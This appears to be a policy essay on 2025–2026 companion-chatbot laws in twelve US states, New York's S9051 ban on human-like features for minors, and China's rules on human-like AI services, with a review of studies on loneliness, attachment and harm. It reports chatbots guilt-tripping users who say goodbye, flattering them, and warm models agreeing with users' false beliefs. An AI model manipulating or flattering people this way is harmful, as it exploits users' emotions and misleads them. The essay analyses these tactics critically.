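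Twelve states had passed laws on companion chatbots by September 2026, according to *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026). California and New York passed theirs in 2025, and the other ten passed theirs in 2026. The total of twelve for the first half of 2026 in MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) includes California and New York. The laws in California, New York and Hawaii are already in force, and the other nine take effect in 2027.

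All twelve require operators to tell users that they are talking to AI and to refer people who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. Most do little to regulate how a chatbot behaves towards adults. Colorado, Georgia, Iowa, New York and Rhode Island require a reminder every three hours that the chatbot is not human, but it can act like a devoted romantic partner between reminders. Washington also requires operators to stop a chatbot from expressly claiming to be human, whatever the user's age.

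The rules for minors are stricter. Most of the laws require reasonable measures against sexual content, emotional manipulation and rewards for spending longer in the app. The Washington and Oregon laws also cover messages in which a chatbot acts abandoned when a child tries to leave. Connecticut bars companies from offering a companion to minors if they could reasonably foresee that it was capable of certain harmful interactions. Almost any language model is capable of them to some degree, so a cautious company might stop offering its companion to minors in Connecticut.

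Whether these laws cover general assistants depends on how they define a chatbot. Future of Privacy Forum's *The Chatbot Moment* (2026) distinguishes definitions based on what a chatbot can do, how it behaves, or what its maker designed or marketed it for. ChatGPT can simulate a friendship, but OpenAI markets it mainly as an assistant, so it is more likely to fall under a definition based on capability than one based on purpose.

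### New York's ban on human-like features for minors

Governor Kathy Hochul signed a much stronger law, S9051, in late October 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 and covers almost any generative AI system that converses with users, not just companions. The text, New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), prohibits twelve "unsafe" features for minors. Several are ordinary parts of a chatbot's manner:

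- suggesting that it is human or alive, or has human emotions, even as a fictional character
- implying that it has a personal or professional relationship with the user
- presenting replies as its own opinions, or making emotional appeals
- flattering the user
- asking about the user's emotions without being prompted
- using personal information that the user gave in an earlier session or more than twelve hours before

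According to a description on the New York State Senate's website, the original bill also covered outputs suggesting that a chatbot had pronouns. The final text does not mention pronouns, so "I can help with your algebra" should be lawful. It is less certain that "I think your second paragraph is weak" would be lawful, because it could count as a personal opinion. Playing Juliet for a student learning Romeo's lines could also be unlawful for a chatbot.

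Justine Gluck, an analyst quoted in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026), said the law leaves it unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". The limit on memory could also do harm. If a girl told a chatbot she wanted to die and returned in distress a week later, the operator might be unable to use what she had said.

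An operator can offer these features only after an age check indicates that the user is an adult. A stated date of birth is not enough, so adults who refuse a check will get the same restricted chatbot as children. The attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation, but the law creates no crime. The law will be the first good American test of what happens when a large state restricts human-like features directly.

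### China's rules on human-like services

China's Interim Measures for human-like AI services, which five government agencies issued on 10 April 2026, took effect on 15 July. They cover services that simulate a human personality and maintain an emotional interaction with the user. They exempt customer service, work assistants and research tools that do not involve a sustained emotional interaction.

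According to Just Security, providers must not design these services to make users of any age emotionally dependent or to replace their real relationships. They must not offer minors a virtual partner or relative, and they need a parent's consent to provide other human-like services to children under fourteen. They must remind users to stop after two hours of continuous use. They must also assess safety before launching a service and again when it reaches a million registered users. Penalties range from warnings to fines and suspension.

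The rules did not ban companions for adults, but the largest companies withdrew some of them. Doubao, with about 345 million monthly users, and Qwen, with about 166 million, shut down the personas users had built. Tencent's Yuanbao had already done so on 30 June. Some users lost companions modelled on dead relatives, though some parents were relieved. All three companies left their general assistants running.

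Like Craigslist after FOSTA, companies facing a vague rule removed a whole feature. But ByteDance, which owns Doubao, directed users to its separate companion app, Maoxiang, and smaller apps also kept running. The rules seem to have pushed companions out of general assistants more than they reduced the total number of companions, though nobody appears to have published figures on how many people moved.

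### How companies would respond to a criminal offence

Operators' response would depend on whether the offence covered harmful replies, as in New Hampshire's law and the GUARD Act, or human-likeness itself, as in Tennessee's abandoned bill.

| Likely response | Offence covering harmful replies | Offence covering human-likeness |
|---|---|---|
| Age checks | Likely if the offence protects only children | Very likely if adults may still use human-like chatbots |
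| A flatter manner | Mostly in emotional conversations | Very likely for anyone the offence protects |
| Refusals | Very likely on suicide, weapons and violence | Likely on romance, role-play and personal opinions |
| Leaving the state | Unlikely for large companies if only fines are at stake | More likely for companion apps |
| Users moving to foreign or downloaded chatbots | Mainly people who want replies that other services refuse | Also people who only want company |

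Age checks would do little to protect a company from an offence like Florida's, which would apply whatever the user's age. Where an offence protects only children, age checks let a company keep serving adults, but they misclassify some users. Suppose that a tenth of a service's million users are minors, and that its software detects 90% of them but wrongly classifies 5% of adults as minors. It would put 90,000 minors and 45,000 adults in the restricted version, and leave 10,000 minors in the adult one. A company that feared prosecution over those 10,000 would set the software to flag more users as minors, which would restrict still more adults.

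An offence covering harmful replies gives a company no direct reason to make its chatbot less human-like. ChatGPT's answers to Phoenix Ikner about guns and crowds would have been just as useful to him in an impersonal tone. A Florida prosecution would therefore be more likely to make ChatGPT refuse such questions than to make it less human-like.

Liability may still give companies an indirect reason to make chatbots less human-like. In a 2025 experiment, Lujain Ibrahim and colleagues at the University of Oxford trained five language models to sound warmer. The warmer versions had error rates 10 to 30 percentage points higher and were more likely to agree with a user's false beliefs, especially when the user sounded sad. If warmth makes a model agree too readily, a company worried about its chatbot's replies on suicide might make the chatbot less warm with distressed users.

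If new instructions and filters did not work well enough, a small operator that rents its model would have to remove the feature, as Character AI did for minors. Even an offence limited to harmful replies could therefore make companion apps less common, while leaving general assistants much as they are.

An offence covering human-likeness would have a larger effect, because a companion app sells human-like company and cannot comply without giving that up. A general assistant could comply by avoiding jokes, sympathy and opinions, but its users would notice, as they did when GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o. Companies would probably make their chatbots less human-like only where the law required it. They can alter a chatbot for a single state, as xAI has done with Grok in Minnesota.

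Leaving a small state might cost a companion app very little. New Hampshire has about 0.4% of the American population, so even if all of Character Technologies' August revenue had come from the United States, the state's share would have been about $22,000. The maximum fine for one misdemeanour there is $20,000. A single conviction could cost the company almost a month's revenue from the state, which would give it a reason to leave that OpenAI would not have.

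If the law criminalised only harmful replies, the people who left mainstream services would mostly be looking for something dangerous. A ban on human-likeness would also drive away people such as a widower who likes to chat in the evening. If he switched to a downloaded model and became suicidal, it might not refer him to a crisis service. Overall use of human-like chatbots would probably still fall, because many people would not bother to switch.

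The threat of prosecution alone would probably make human-like chatbots only slightly less common for adults and more noticeably so for children, unless a state adopts heavier penalties, such as suspension. Civil suits and New York's law are likely to have a greater effect.

### Would a decline be good for users?

One argument for human-like chatbots is that they can reduce loneliness. De Freitas and colleagues found that talking to an AI companion reduced people's loneliness about as much as talking to another person, and more than watching videos. The main reason seemed to be that users felt heard. But most of the experiments measured loneliness just after a conversation, and the longest lasted only a week.

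A randomised trial of Therabot, a chatbot built for therapy, found larger benefits. Michael Heinz and colleagues (2025) gave it to about half of 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of eating disorders, and put the rest on a waiting list. After four weeks, symptoms of depression had fallen by an average of 51% among the users with depression, much more than among those on the waiting list. Researchers monitored the conversations, which companion apps do not normally do, so the result is weak evidence about a chatbot that acts as a boyfriend.

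Neither study isolates human-likeness. Cathy Mengying Fang and colleagues (2025) came closer in a trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI. They assigned 981 adults to use ChatGPT for four weeks through text, a neutral voice, or a more expressive voice. The expressive voice did not make people clearly worse off. In every group, those who used ChatGPT most were lonelier and more dependent on it, but participants chose how much to use it, so loneliness may have caused the heavy use. The trial also had no group without a chatbot.

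Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues (2025) tested this more directly by adjusting how strongly a model sought a relationship with its users, in trials with more than 3,500 people. Relationship-seeking models made people more attached, but a month of conversations brought no clear improvement in their psychological health. This is the best evidence against deliberately building chatbots that try to form relationships. It is weaker evidence for a criminal ban, because the lack of a clear benefit does not show that the chatbots cause harm.

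The evidence of harm is stronger for particular tactics. De Freitas and colleagues found that when users said goodbye to popular companion apps, more than a third of the replies used guilt or other emotional pressure to keep them talking. In experiments, these replies prolonged conversations considerably. Myra Cheng and colleagues (2025) found that after a chatbot flattered people about a personal quarrel, they were more convinced that they were right and less willing to make peace. They also preferred the flattering chatbot, which gives companies a commercial reason to keep the flattery.

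There is much less experimental evidence about children. Common Sense Media found that children who used AI daily or weekly were more likely to feel lonely, but this is only a correlation. A quarter of the children who had discussed their feelings with AI sometimes felt that it understood them better than most people did. That feeling could comfort an isolated child, or lead the child to stop confiding in anyone else.

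Trials of this size also cannot detect rare but severe harms. If a companion contributed to one suicide for every 100,000 users, there would probably be none in a trial of 1,000 people, but there would be 120 among the users of a service with 12 million. An app that helps users on average may therefore still be unsafe for the most vulnerable. Individual tragedies also don't show how losing the app would affect everyone else.

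On this evidence, a general decline in human-like chatbots would have uncertain benefits for adults and would take away something many of them value. The case for keeping children away from simulated romance is stronger, since they would lose little and the possible harm is severe. Users of any age would probably benefit from less flattery and fewer attempts to make them feel guilty for leaving. Legislators could restrict these tactics without banning warmth, and companies could keep their chatbots running after dropping them.
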